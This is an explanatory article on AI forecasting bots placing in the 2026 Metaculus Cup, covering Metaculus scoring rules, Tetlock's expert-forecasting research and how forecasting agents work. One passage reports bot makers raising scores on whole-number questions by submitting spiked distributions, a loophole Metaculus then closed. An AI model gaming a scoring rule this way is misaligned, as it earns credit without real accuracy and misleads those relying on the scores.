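# Commentary on AI winning the 2026 Metaculus Cup, from The Economist to Tim Harford

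## What the Metaculus Cup is and how forecasts are scored

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest that the website Metaculus runs three times a year. Both people and AI systems can enter. In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place, the first time an AI had won. The Economist and Tim Harford, a columnist at the Financial Times, then discussed whether AI has matched the best human forecasters and whether people should hand forecasting over to it.

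Metaculus is a forecasting site started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Its users enter probabilities instead of buying and selling as they would in a prediction market. The site scores each user and combines their forecasts into a "Community Prediction", the median of everyone's current forecast with extra weight on recent ones. That median is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters.

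### Questions and resolution

A forecasting question names an event, a deadline and the evidence that will determine the answer. In its introduction to the Cup for beginners, Metaculus contrasts a warning of "a big risk of recession sometime soon", which commits the forecaster to nothing, with a forecast of a 60% chance of a US recession within twelve months, which is specific enough to record.

A question's resolution criteria matter more than its headline. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, because two careful readers who understand them differently are in effect forecasting different things. An administrator at Metaculus later resolves the question as Yes or No if it is binary, or as a value if it is numeric. For example, a question about the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026 resolved at $4.103 a gallon, based on official figures. If nobody can establish what happened,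 the administrator marks the question Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed, the administrator annuls it. Neither kind counts toward anyone's score. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the site annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for bots, meaning AI systems that enter forecasts without a person choosing each one.

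A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and the same holds at other probabilities, such as 20% and 90%. Anyone can check this against the forecaster's record. If one event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, that doesn't prove the forecaster made a mistake, since such events fail to happen three times in ten.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. In that same spring tournament, 67% of the binary questions resolved No, so someone who answered 33% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would have been useless. A good score therefore also has to depend on how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't.

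### Seasons, prizes and entrants

Metaculus created the Cup in 2025 out of an older quarterly contest. It has spring, summer and fall seasons, each four months long. About four new questions open every Monday, with extra ones when news breaks, for a total of roughly 50 or 60 a season. Many close early, though some stay open until the season ends. At the launch, Metaculus's example questions included who would win the 2025 Tour de France and what defense spending target NATO would adopt at its summit.

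Part of the $5,000 prize pool is for accuracy and part is for the ten best written comments. For the fall 2026 season, which runs from August 28 to January 1, Metaculus (2026) promised another $2,500 if the Community Prediction beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras.

Under Metaculus's general competition rules (Metaculus, 2025), anyone aged 13 or over, except staff and their families, can enter once for free, without sharing an account. Bots may compete in the Cup but cannot win prizes, so the systems that came first and second in September competed only for rank. People may use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting bots, writes that the best human forecasters already do. The human results therefore don't show how well people forecast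 without AI.

### Scoring a single forecast

The oldest of the usual measures is the Brier score. Write *q* for the probability that a forecaster gave to the event, and *x* for the outcome, 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*q* − *x*)²

The result is then averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both "Yes" and "No", which doubles every score. The political scientist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament used the doubled scale, so AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.32 for a forecaster who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time. The same record scores 0.16 on the scale used here.

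Metaculus builds its scores on logarithms instead. If *P* is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, then

log score = ln *P*

On the log score, a forecaster who gave the outcome 100% gets 0, and everyone else gets a negative number. The log and Brier scores differ most at the extremes. Someone who says 99.9% and is wrong has a Brier score of 0.998, hardly worse than the 0.980 of someone who said 99%. On the log score, moving from 99% to 99.9% lowers the score by 2.3 points if the forecaster is wrong, from −4.6 to −6.9, and raises it by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal.

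A log score of −0.5 means little by itself, because it might come from a hard question or a careless forecaster. So Metaculus compares it with something. The baseline score compares it with a forecaster who knows nothing and says 50%:

baseline score = 100 × (log₂ *P* + 1)

The peer score, which decides the Cup, compares it with the other people and bots on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of all the others)

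A head-to-head score makes the same comparison between only two forecasters or teams, A and B:

head-to-head score of A against B = 100 × ln(*P*ᴬ / *P*ᴮ)

Zero means the two did equally well. Here is how three forecasters would score on one yes/no question if they said 60%, 80% and 95%.

| Outcome | Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 60% | 0.160 | −0.51 | +26 | −37.4 |
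| Event happens | 80% | 0.040 | −0.22 | +68 | +5.8 |
| Event happens | 95% | 0.003 | −0.05 | +93 | +31.6 |
| Event does not happen | 60% | 0.360 | −0.92 | −32 | +138.6 |
| Event does not happen | 80% | 0.640 | −1.61 | −132 | +34.7 |
| Event does not happen | 95% | 0.903 | −3.00 | −332 | −173.3 |

The +5.8 is 100 times the difference between the 80% forecaster's log score (−0.223) and the average of the other two (−0.281, from −0.511 and −0.051). The peer scores for each outcome always add up to zero. If the event does not happen, the 80% forecaster gains 34.7 points despite being badly wrong, because the 95% forecaster was worse. Head to head, the 95% forecaster beats the 80% forecaster by 17.2 points if the event happens and loses by 138.6 if it does not.

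The Community Prediction has an average peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in Metaculus's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Two forecasters' scores on a single binary question can differ by at most about 691 points, because the site accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. One is to score a forecast by *P*, the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, forecasters predict whether a fair die will land on six. Under this rule, an honest forecaster who says 17% averages 0.72, while one who exaggerates and says 5% averages 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecaster does better, averaging −0.45 to the other's −0.54.

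The proof for the Brier score takes one line, which Aldous (2019) sets out. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty of the event, which is the same for every forecaster. The second is a penalty on the forecast, which is zero only when *q* = *p*.

For the log score, the expected value is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it, so the expected score is again highest at the honest forecast, *q* = *p*. The peer score peaks at the same point because it only subtracts other people's scores, which don't depend on the forecaster's own forecast. If the true chance of the event in the table is 80%, the expected peer scores are −2.2 for the forecaster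 who said 60%, +11.6 for the one who said 80% and −9.4 for the one who said 95%.

A forecaster with a lower expected score can still have a better chance of winning. In that example, the 95% forecaster has the worst expected score of the three but comes top 80% of the time. In a contest with one question, overconfidence would be the best way to finish first. This incentive shrinks as the number of questions grows, and Metaculus describes its tournament method as "effectively proper" for the top quarter of forecasters when there are enough independent questions.

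Fifty is not very many. Take fifty independent events, each with a true chance of 70%, and let one forecaster say 70% every time and another 60%. The second forecaster gets the better total, on the Brier score and the log score alike, whenever 32 or fewer of the events happen, which is about 22% of the time. It would take roughly 340 such questions before the better forecaster's expected lead reached twice its standard error. (Real forecasters disagree by much more than ten points on some questions and not at all on others, so these numbers are only a guide.)

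### From single forecasts to a Cup total

A forecast on Metaculus stands until the forecaster changes it, and the score for a question is an average over the whole time the question was open. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a question stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no prediction on day one, says 40% on day two, 70% on days three and four, and 80% on day five. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. Peer scores are averaged the same way, so someone who starts forecasting halfway through and has a peer score of 20 from then on gets 10 for the question.

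Coverage is the share of a question's open period during which a forecaster had an active forecast. It affects results in the Cup through each entrant's total score. Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their peer scores, giving less weight to questions whose outcomes are strongly linked and counting skipped questions as zero. The prize money for accuracy is proportional to the square of that sum, so a forecaster with twice the points of another gets four times the money.

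Participation therefore counts for a lot. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 1,130 people entered the Spring 2026 Cup, but only 54 forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. One of the site's own bots came 33rd, which is in the top 3% of the field but a little below the middle of those 54. The season-long format also suits a program that can revisit every open question each morning, whereas a person with a job has to find the time.

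When a question resolves early, Metaculus scores the remaining days until the scheduled close as zero. This prevents forecasters from exploiting questions that can resolve Yes early but No only at the deadline, such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. If the score covered only the days before resolution, a forecaster could start near 100%, collect a high score if the event happened immediately, and otherwise drop to a sensible number later.

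Its example is an employee with a 20% chance of losing the job this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. Without the zeros, forecasting honestly has an expected baseline score of +36, compared with +68 for starting at 99%. With the zeros, the expected scores are +56 for the honest forecast and +48 for starting at 99%. The drawback of the zeros is that a forecaster who correctly predicts an event that happens early may get very few points.

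Copying the Community Prediction is harder to prevent. Anyone who matched it throughout would do decently, so many tournament questions hide it for an initial period. It then becomes visible, and the Cup's introductory page advises entrants to look at it. A high place in the Cup can therefore reflect good use of the Community Prediction as well as independent insight.

### Numeric questions

On a numeric question, a forecaster submits a probability distribution, drawn as a curve over the range of possible answers. The log score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the true value. Metaculus scales the range to a length of 1, so a flat curve has height 1, and a curve that spreads all the probability evenly over one-tenth of the range has height 10 there. Metaculus also adds a thin layer of height 0.01 to every curve, which keeps a forecaster from losing an infinite number of points on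 a miss, and it caps the height at about 35.

The baseline score for these questions is 100 × ln(height) / 2 when the answer must fall inside the range. The forecaster with the narrow curve gets about +115 if the answer falls inside the curve and −230 if it falls outside. Metaculus divides by two so that numeric and binary questions carry similar weight on average. Its published peer score formula does not show this halving, but the published maximum of 408 points implies it, since 100 × ln(35 / 0.01) is about 816.

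The log score depends only on the height of the forecast distribution at the true value. *Scoring Rules* gives the example of two people predicting the number of goals in a soccer match. If they give the same probability to the correct number, they get the same log score, even if one of them also thought a very different number quite likely. Under other rules, the score also depends on how far the predicted values are from the true one.

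Scoring forecasts by the height of the curve also created a loophole. Some numeric questions can have only whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. A few bot makers noticed that they could raise their scores, without knowing any more about Airbus, by putting tall spikes on the whole numbers and nothing in between. A bot can submit such a curve through the site's programming interface, while a person has to shape it by clicking on a screen. When Metaculus finds such a question, it removes the advantage by converting the question to a "discrete" one, with a separate probability for each possible answer.

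### The Cup and two other comparisons

Commentators tend to lump the Cup together with other tests. For example, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites both the Cup and a benchmark called ForecastBench as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans.

The Cup ranks whoever chooses to enter by a total score that combines accuracy and participation. De Neufville compared its results to those of exhibition matches. Metaculus also runs a bots-only tournament as part of its FutureEval programme. This tournament compares the ten best bots, as a team, with ten "Pro" forecasters whom the site picks for their records, on a shared subset of questions and at a single moment. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that the Pros led by 0.26 points a question, which was not statistically significant. ForecastBench compares AI systems with the general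 public and with superforecasters, Tetlock's name for people who stayed among the most accurate in his tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which discussed the benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024.

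## Philip Tetlock's studies of expert forecasters, from the 1980s to 2015

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock noticed that respected, highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. The research programme that gave rise to the word "superforecaster" began with that disagreement. Harford (2026) also starts from it in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, and asks what the word "expert" meant if experts could differ that much.

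Experts disagree in every field, but here events never settled the argument. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock gives the example of Ronald Reagan's Star Wars missile-defence programme. Admirers thought it had destabilised the Soviet empire and hastened the end of the cold war. Detractors thought it had wasted billions and risked a ferocious escalation. Deciding who was right would require knowing how history would have gone without Reagan.

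Forecasts were nearly as hard to judge. Nobody could score vague ones, and a forecaster who seemed wrong could always reply that the event had almost happened or would still happen (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). Tetlock therefore asked for numerical forecasts on questions with checkable answers, and asked enough questions that the excuses specific to each case would cancel out.

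### The study behind *Expert Political Judgment*

The study ran from 1984 to 2004. Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living from political and economic judgment, in universities, government, think tanks, business and journalism. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, according to Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Many were wary of taking part, so Tetlock had to promise them anonymity.

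Published counts of the experts' forecasts vary a lot. Tetlock and colleagues give about 29,000, and the Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising one of his talks, gives 28,000. *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio interview, gives more than 82,000. This figure is probably higher because each question asked for three probabilities and it counts them separately (three times 28,000 is 84,000).

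Tetlock's questions typically offered three possible outcomes. For example, a government could lose its position at the next election, keep it or strengthen it, and GDP growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for how well they separated outcomes that happened from those that didn't.

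He also needed something to compare the experts with. One baseline was pure ignorance, a third of the probability on each outcome. Another was a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The rest were formulas. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post about the book, lists the results on Tetlock's overall accuracy measure, on which higher is better and the average expert comes out at zero. ("Foxes" and "hedgehogs" are two kinds of expert, explained below.)

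| Forecaster or formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models that predict a quantity from past values of itself and of related quantities | 0.07 |
| Extrapolation of each case's own recent past, cautious version | 0.035 |
| The same, aggressive version | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| How often each outcome occurred over the whole period, including the years still to come | 0.00 |
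| Equal probabilities | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| How often each outcome occurred in the recent past, two versions | −0.025 and −0.045 |

The experts beat equal probabilities by 0.01, and the best statistical models beat the experts by seven times as much. On the book's other measure, those models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. But one formula, which copied the frequencies of the recent past, did worse than equal probabilities.

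### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock looked for what separated the better experts from the worse ones and found the clearest difference in how they thought. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and being on the left or the right made no significant difference. Fame had a mild negative correlation with accuracy.

Tetlock took the labels "fox" and "hedgehog" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had borrowed them from a fragment of Greek poetry: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs work within one tradition and stretch its central idea to fit every case. Foxes draw on many sources, tolerate contradiction and change their minds more readily. Most people fall somewhere between the two.

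Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much experts should change their minds after a surprise, given the odds they stated beforehand. Collins reports that foxes moved about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs 19%. If confidence in a theory should have dropped from 80% to 60%, the average fox would have lowered it to about 68% and the average hedgehog to about 76%.

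Hedgehogs forecast worse inside their own field than outside it, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their big idea.

The foxes' advantage has limits that popular retellings tend to omit. The mean forecast of all the hedgehogs was about as accurate as that of all the foxes, because the hedgehogs' more extreme errors cancelled out. Foxes could also be too open-minded. When Tetlock had experts split the question of Quebec's secession from Canada into many detailed scenarios, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average instead of 1. The foxes' added up to 2.09, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level even after they had adjusted the totals. Foxes were also less accurate than simple extrapolation.

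### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

Harford sums up the 2005 book by writing that the specialists "were barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that no chimps took part. The phrase is a more colorful way of describing random guessing, and even that description is slightly inaccurate, because the chimp in the table puts a third on each outcome instead of picking one. A chimp that threw a dart and put 100% on whichever outcome it hit would do far worse. Its squared errors, added up over the three outcomes, would average 1.33, against 0.67 for the even split.

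The joke therefore compares only the average expert with a forecaster who favours no outcome, and on that comparison Harford's "barely" is right. The result also averages over very different questions. Tetlock and Gardner, in *Superforecasting* (2015), complain that people retelling the result garbled it into "all expert forecasts are useless". Experts beat chance most easily on questions about one year ahead, and their accuracy declined with distance until it approached the chimp's at three to five years.

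The joke also leaves out the undergraduates. Collins calls their performance "truly woeful", so the study doesn't support ignoring experts and trusting the general public instead. In the interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock named overconfidence as the major finding. This matters because experts who are no better than chance do much more damage when they are sure of their forecasts than when they know how poor those forecasts are.

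The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the test was unfair to the experts. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, he observes that Tetlock left out questions that specialists would find dumb. That removed matters on which a field has a solid consensus, where experts should most easily beat everyone else. This is a good objection to the chimp comparison, but it does less to explain why the formulas beat the experts on the same hard questions. The experts also had little reason to try hard, since they were anonymous and not competing for anything. Tetlock and colleagues later conceded that the study was not designed to bring out the experts' best work.

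### The intelligence agencies' tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid five university-based teams to compete at forecasting from September 2011 to June 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. Each team had to submit its probabilities every morning at nine, Eastern time. The teams forecast nearly 500 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would lose power or whether North Korea would test a nuclear device. Most forecasts looked between one month and one year ahead.

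Although the 2005 results favored statistical models, the project had none for most of its questions, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later paper by members of the project. A formula can extend a long series of growth rates, but no such series exists for the fall of a particular dictator. Tetlock and Gardner agreed that a well-validated algorithm should replace judgment wherever one exists, but in 2015 they thought that machines were still "a long way off" from the kind of forecasting their best volunteers did.

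So the project used human forecasters and ran experiments on them. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The volunteers were 83% male and 76% American. Anyone who answered enough questions got $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy.

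The researchers then randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and different ways of working. The better of the two training modules, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, to average the polls, models and expert estimates they could find, and to watch for overconfidence. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some worked in teams that shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning. Training and teamwork both helped in both years. The result for teams goes against the old worry that discussion makes a crowd less wise by making everyone's errors alike.

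The last ingredient was the method of combining the forecasts. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, explain it. Each probability *q* becomes odds, *q*/(1 − *q*). The algorithm takes the geometric mean of everyone's odds, with more weight on recent forecasts and on people with better records or more effort behind them, and raises the result to a power *a*:

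combined odds = (weighted geometric mean of individual odds)ᵃ

Suppose three equally weighted forecasters say 70%, 75% and 80%. Their odds are 2.33, 3 and 4, and the geometric mean is 3.04, or 75%. With *a* = 1.5 (chosen for illustration), the odds rise to 5.29 and the forecast to 84%. The justification for a forecast more confident than any of the three is that each forecaster may hold different evidence. In that case, the group knows more than any member does, and a plain average is too close to 50%. The project estimated *a* from past results, so it could also be below 1, which would move the combined forecast closer to 50%.

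Tetlock and colleagues estimated in 2014 that recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and putting them in teams or prediction markets each improved accuracy by about 10%. Their algorithm for combining forecasts improved accuracy by 35% over plain averaging. The project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams.

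### How large the superforecasters' lead was

At the end of the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues scored everyone on the doubled Brier scale, so the second-year averages below are half of those they reported.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
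|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week, when much more was known. They also did better in the later years of the tournament. In the 2019 chapter, their average error is 0.093, compared with 0.136 for trained team members and 0.189 for untrained individuals, so it is about 32% lower than the first group's and 51% lower than the second's.

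In the description at the front of *Superforecasting*, the publisher says superforecasters are 60% more accurate than regular forecasters. In the book's first chapter, however, 60% is the margin by which the whole project beat the control group in its first year, before any superforecaster teams existed. That margin was due in large part to the algorithm.

*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives a rough illustration of the superforecasters' lead over ordinary forecasters. If both groups correctly predict half of the events that happen, superforecasters raise a false alarm on 16% of the events that don't happen, and ordinary forecasters on 31%.

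Some of the top 2% of any large group after one season will have been lucky, so their scores should slip back towards the average in the next. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that in the second year. They also reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that accuracy held up two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. This is strong evidence of skill, but weaker evidence of how much skill each person had alone. When the project selected these forecasters, it also gave them excellent teammates and a flattering title, and either could have hidden some slipping back. There was no comparison group of equally good forecasters left to work by themselves, and Tetlock and colleagues listed the effect of the label among the things they still wanted to test.

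Effort also contributed to superforecasters' accuracy. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. In the 2019 chapter, how often people updated their forecasts was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy.

When researchers rounded forecasts to a seven-step scale like the one US intelligence analysts use, the average error grew by 0.5% for untrained individuals and by 6.1% for superforecasters. This suggests that the difference between a superforecaster's 62% and 70% was usually informative.

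Good methods still failed on some questions. One question, from September 2011, was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly how often such events happened in a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone.

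### Did they beat intelligence analysts?

The most repeated claim about the project is that its amateurs beat professional analysts who had access to classified data. Tetlock and Gardner write that the project did this, and in the 2019 chapter Mellers and colleagues put the margin at 30%, citing a study by Goldstein and others.

That study assessed a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. According to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, IARPA had set up classified markets before the public tournament, in which employees with access to top-secret information bet on future events. In 2022, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also described the comparison as one with an analysts' market, but they gave only one range, 25% to 70% lower Brier scores, for the control group, the rival teams and that market together.

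So the comparison was between two crowds, each with its own way of pooling forecasts. If the project's algorithm did 35% better than plain averaging, a 30% lead over a market need not mean that the volunteers were better forecasters than the analysts. One can't just subtract one figure from the other, because a market does more than take a plain average. No one scored the analysts' ordinary work, which they mostly express in phrases such as "likely" or on the seven-step scale. The evidence supports the claim that a well-organised crowd of volunteers using public information beat a market of insiders. These results can't settle whether a typical superforecaster would beat a typical analyst if both worked alone on the same question.

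### What the title certifies

In its original sense, a superforecaster is someone who finished a season in the top 2% of the Good Judgment Project. The rank is relative to the project's other forecasters, who as a group scored above the general population in intelligence and political knowledge, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015). It doesn't imply expertise in any particular subject. It also doesn't imply a fixed level of accuracy, because the superforecasters' score of 0.093 depends on how hard their questions were.

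IARPA's question writers aimed for events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, so that forecasting them would be neither hopeless nor trivial, and they needed answers soon enough to give the forecasters feedback. In 2022 the essayist Nassim Taleb and co-authors attacked the programme as a "masquerade", because the worst wars and pandemics are rare and the tournaments had shown nothing about them. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answered that the tournaments had never been meant to, and that better short-range forecasts might still give early warning of disasters. They agreed, however, that nobody had tested whether superforecasters' methods work on very unlikely, very large events, and they saw statistical reasons to expect the forecasters' advantage to shrink towards zero as events get rarer.

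The tournament questions also looked much less far ahead than the three to five years at which the accuracy of Tetlock's earlier experts had fallen towards chance. Tetlock and Gardner say their best forecasters can see up to about a year and a half ahead. If an AI system ties with superforecasters in a comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, it has matched very good generalists on the questions asked, but the tie doesn't show that either can predict events five years ahead.

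## How AI forecasters caught up, from 2024 to August 2026

In 2015 Tetlock and Gardner thought machines were far from matching their best volunteers, and they were right for most of the next decade. At the end of 2024, no AI had finished in the top 100 of a major forecasting competition, according to Andersen's *AI Is Getting Scary Good at Making Predictions* (The Atlantic, February 2026). By August 2026 a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup.

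### From outside the top 100 to third place

Early in 2025, two of Metaculus's own bots stood 277th and 299th in the site's quarterly contest. Metaculus asked whether one of its bots would finish in the top 100. The Pro forecasters gave this a 0.7% chance, and a group of bots gave it 81%. One of Metaculus's bots did finish in the top 100, and Metaculus concluded that the Pros had put too much weight on the poor start. The bots' forecast beat the Pros' by about 475 points on the head-to-head score.

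After that, the best bot's place improved every season. The last column gives the place of a much simpler bot that Metaculus runs for comparison.

| Contest | Best bot | Its place | Entrants | Simple Metaculus bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Metaculus bot using OpenAI's o1 model | 25th | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic | 8th | 549 | 37th |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic | 4th | 539 | 23rd |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen | 3rd | 1,130 | 33rd |

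Toby Shevlane, chief executive of the London start-up Mantic, wanted to celebrate the eighth place but worried that it came from a few lucky guesses, Andersen reports in a passage that Gardner quotes in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*. Mantic had finished five places below the Community Prediction in the summer. The new version it entered in the fall did better, beating a weighted average of all the human forecasts, which few people manage.

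The simple bots, which were ordinary language models with access to the news, forecast about as well as a typical regular participant. In the fall, for example, the simple bot's score would have put it 23rd among the 42 entrants that forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. The places near the top went to companies that had built more elaborate systems around a language model.

Forecasters kept underestimating the bots. In Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), a question about the summer 2025 Cup, they expected the best bot to score 40% of the top five participants' average. Mantic scored over 80%. Before the fall Cup, 15 forecasters expected Mantic to finish eighth. In July 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning that summer's Cup at 15%, and a bot won. These errors aren't independent, since anyone who misjudged the speed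 of progress once would probably do so again.

### Earlier claims, based on past questions

Some researchers had announced much earlier that AI could match human forecasters, but they had mostly tested it on questions that had already resolved.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) describes one of the first complete AI forecasting systems, built by Halawi and colleagues. They gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 extra training on forecasting questions, connected it to news searches and averaged several of its predictions. The system was almost as accurate as the human crowd.

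Later in 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* presented a bot called FiveThirtyNine. On 177 past events, the bot was 87.7% accurate, give or take 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd was 87.0% accurate, so the margin of error was twice the bot's lead. On the Brier score, the bot beat the crowd (0.0934 to 0.0952) only after its developers corrected its calibration, which they did not do for the crowd. Without that correction, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Halawi then tried the bot on a different set of questions and could not reproduce the result.

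Tests on past questions are easy to spoil. The model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to pretend otherwise doesn't work well. A search with a cutoff date can also return pages written or updated later. Tournament questions avoid these problems because, as Gardner points out, nobody knows the answers yet. That is why eighth place in a live contest impressed people who had dismissed earlier announcements.

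### How a forecasting agent handles one question

A forecasting agent is a language model plus a program, called a scaffold, that guides the model through a long research process. Scott Alexander tried one for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, so Alexander used an agent built by the start-up FutureSearch to estimate the probability that colds would become half as common by 2040. The agent produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, at a cost of $8.

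An agent has to settle what would count as a yes before it can estimate anything. "Half as many colds" could refer to the total number of colds or to the number of people who catch one in a given year. In the Metaculus Cup, the resolution criteria usually decide such points, and the agent has to read them closely. When users type in their own questions, someone has to write the criteria. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes Delphi, a homemade agent that starts by turning the user's words into a yes/no question with clear criteria.

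The agent then searches repeatedly, using what it finds to decide what to look up next. Two minutes into the question about colds, FutureSearch's agent had started three subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each do part of the work. They had read 16 websites, and the agent was investigating whether a technical standard for cleaning indoor air could spread to ordinary homes. By the end it could cite 212 sources. When researchers removed the search tool from another agent in a live test, its Brier score was 3.6 times as high.

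The agent searches partly for base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. For colds, it cited no earlier case of anyone halving the rate, so it used the closest history it could find. Fifty years of vaccine work had failed against more than 200 viruses. Even the covid lockdowns had only modestly reduced infections with rhinoviruses, the most common cause of colds, and those infections rebounded immediately.

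The agent also broke the question into parts. The science had to work, the products had to get through trials and approval in time, and large numbers of people had to use them against a mild illness. The result also had to be measurable, which is difficult because the United States doesn't routinely count colds. The agent's explanation gave no separate probabilities, but if, for illustration, each condition had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. If the rate halved and nobody could show it, the question might well resolve No, so the 7% partly reflects the chance that a real drop would go unmeasured.

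A single estimate from a language model is unreliable because the model's output is partly random, so agents make several. Metaculus had its simple bots search once and then answer the same prompt five times. Delphi uses ten agents that each do their own research. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so some builders mix models from different companies.

The scaffold then combines the estimates, either by taking their mean or median or by passing everything to a supervisor. The supervisor is another run of the model that finds where the agents disagree, researches those points further and produces a final estimate. Delphi uses a supervisor, following a design from the investment firm Bridgewater.

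Many builders also correct the agent's calibration. Bridgewater's researchers found that language models tend to hedge toward 50%. The usual remedy works on odds:

corrected odds = *c* × (original odds)ᵃ

Builders choose *a* and *c* to fit the agent's record on questions that have already resolved. If *c* is 1, this is the rule the Good Judgment Project used to make its crowd's forecasts more confident. With *a* = 1.5, a forecast of 30% becomes 22%, and 7% becomes 2%. A correction of this kind lowered the average Brier score of bots' yes/no forecasts from the first half of 2025 by 0.016.

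The process ended there for Alexander because he wanted a single answer, but an agent in the Cup has to keep its forecasts current for months. Preseen's agent monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travel schedule. For another question, it read Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's electoral board, according to de Neufville.

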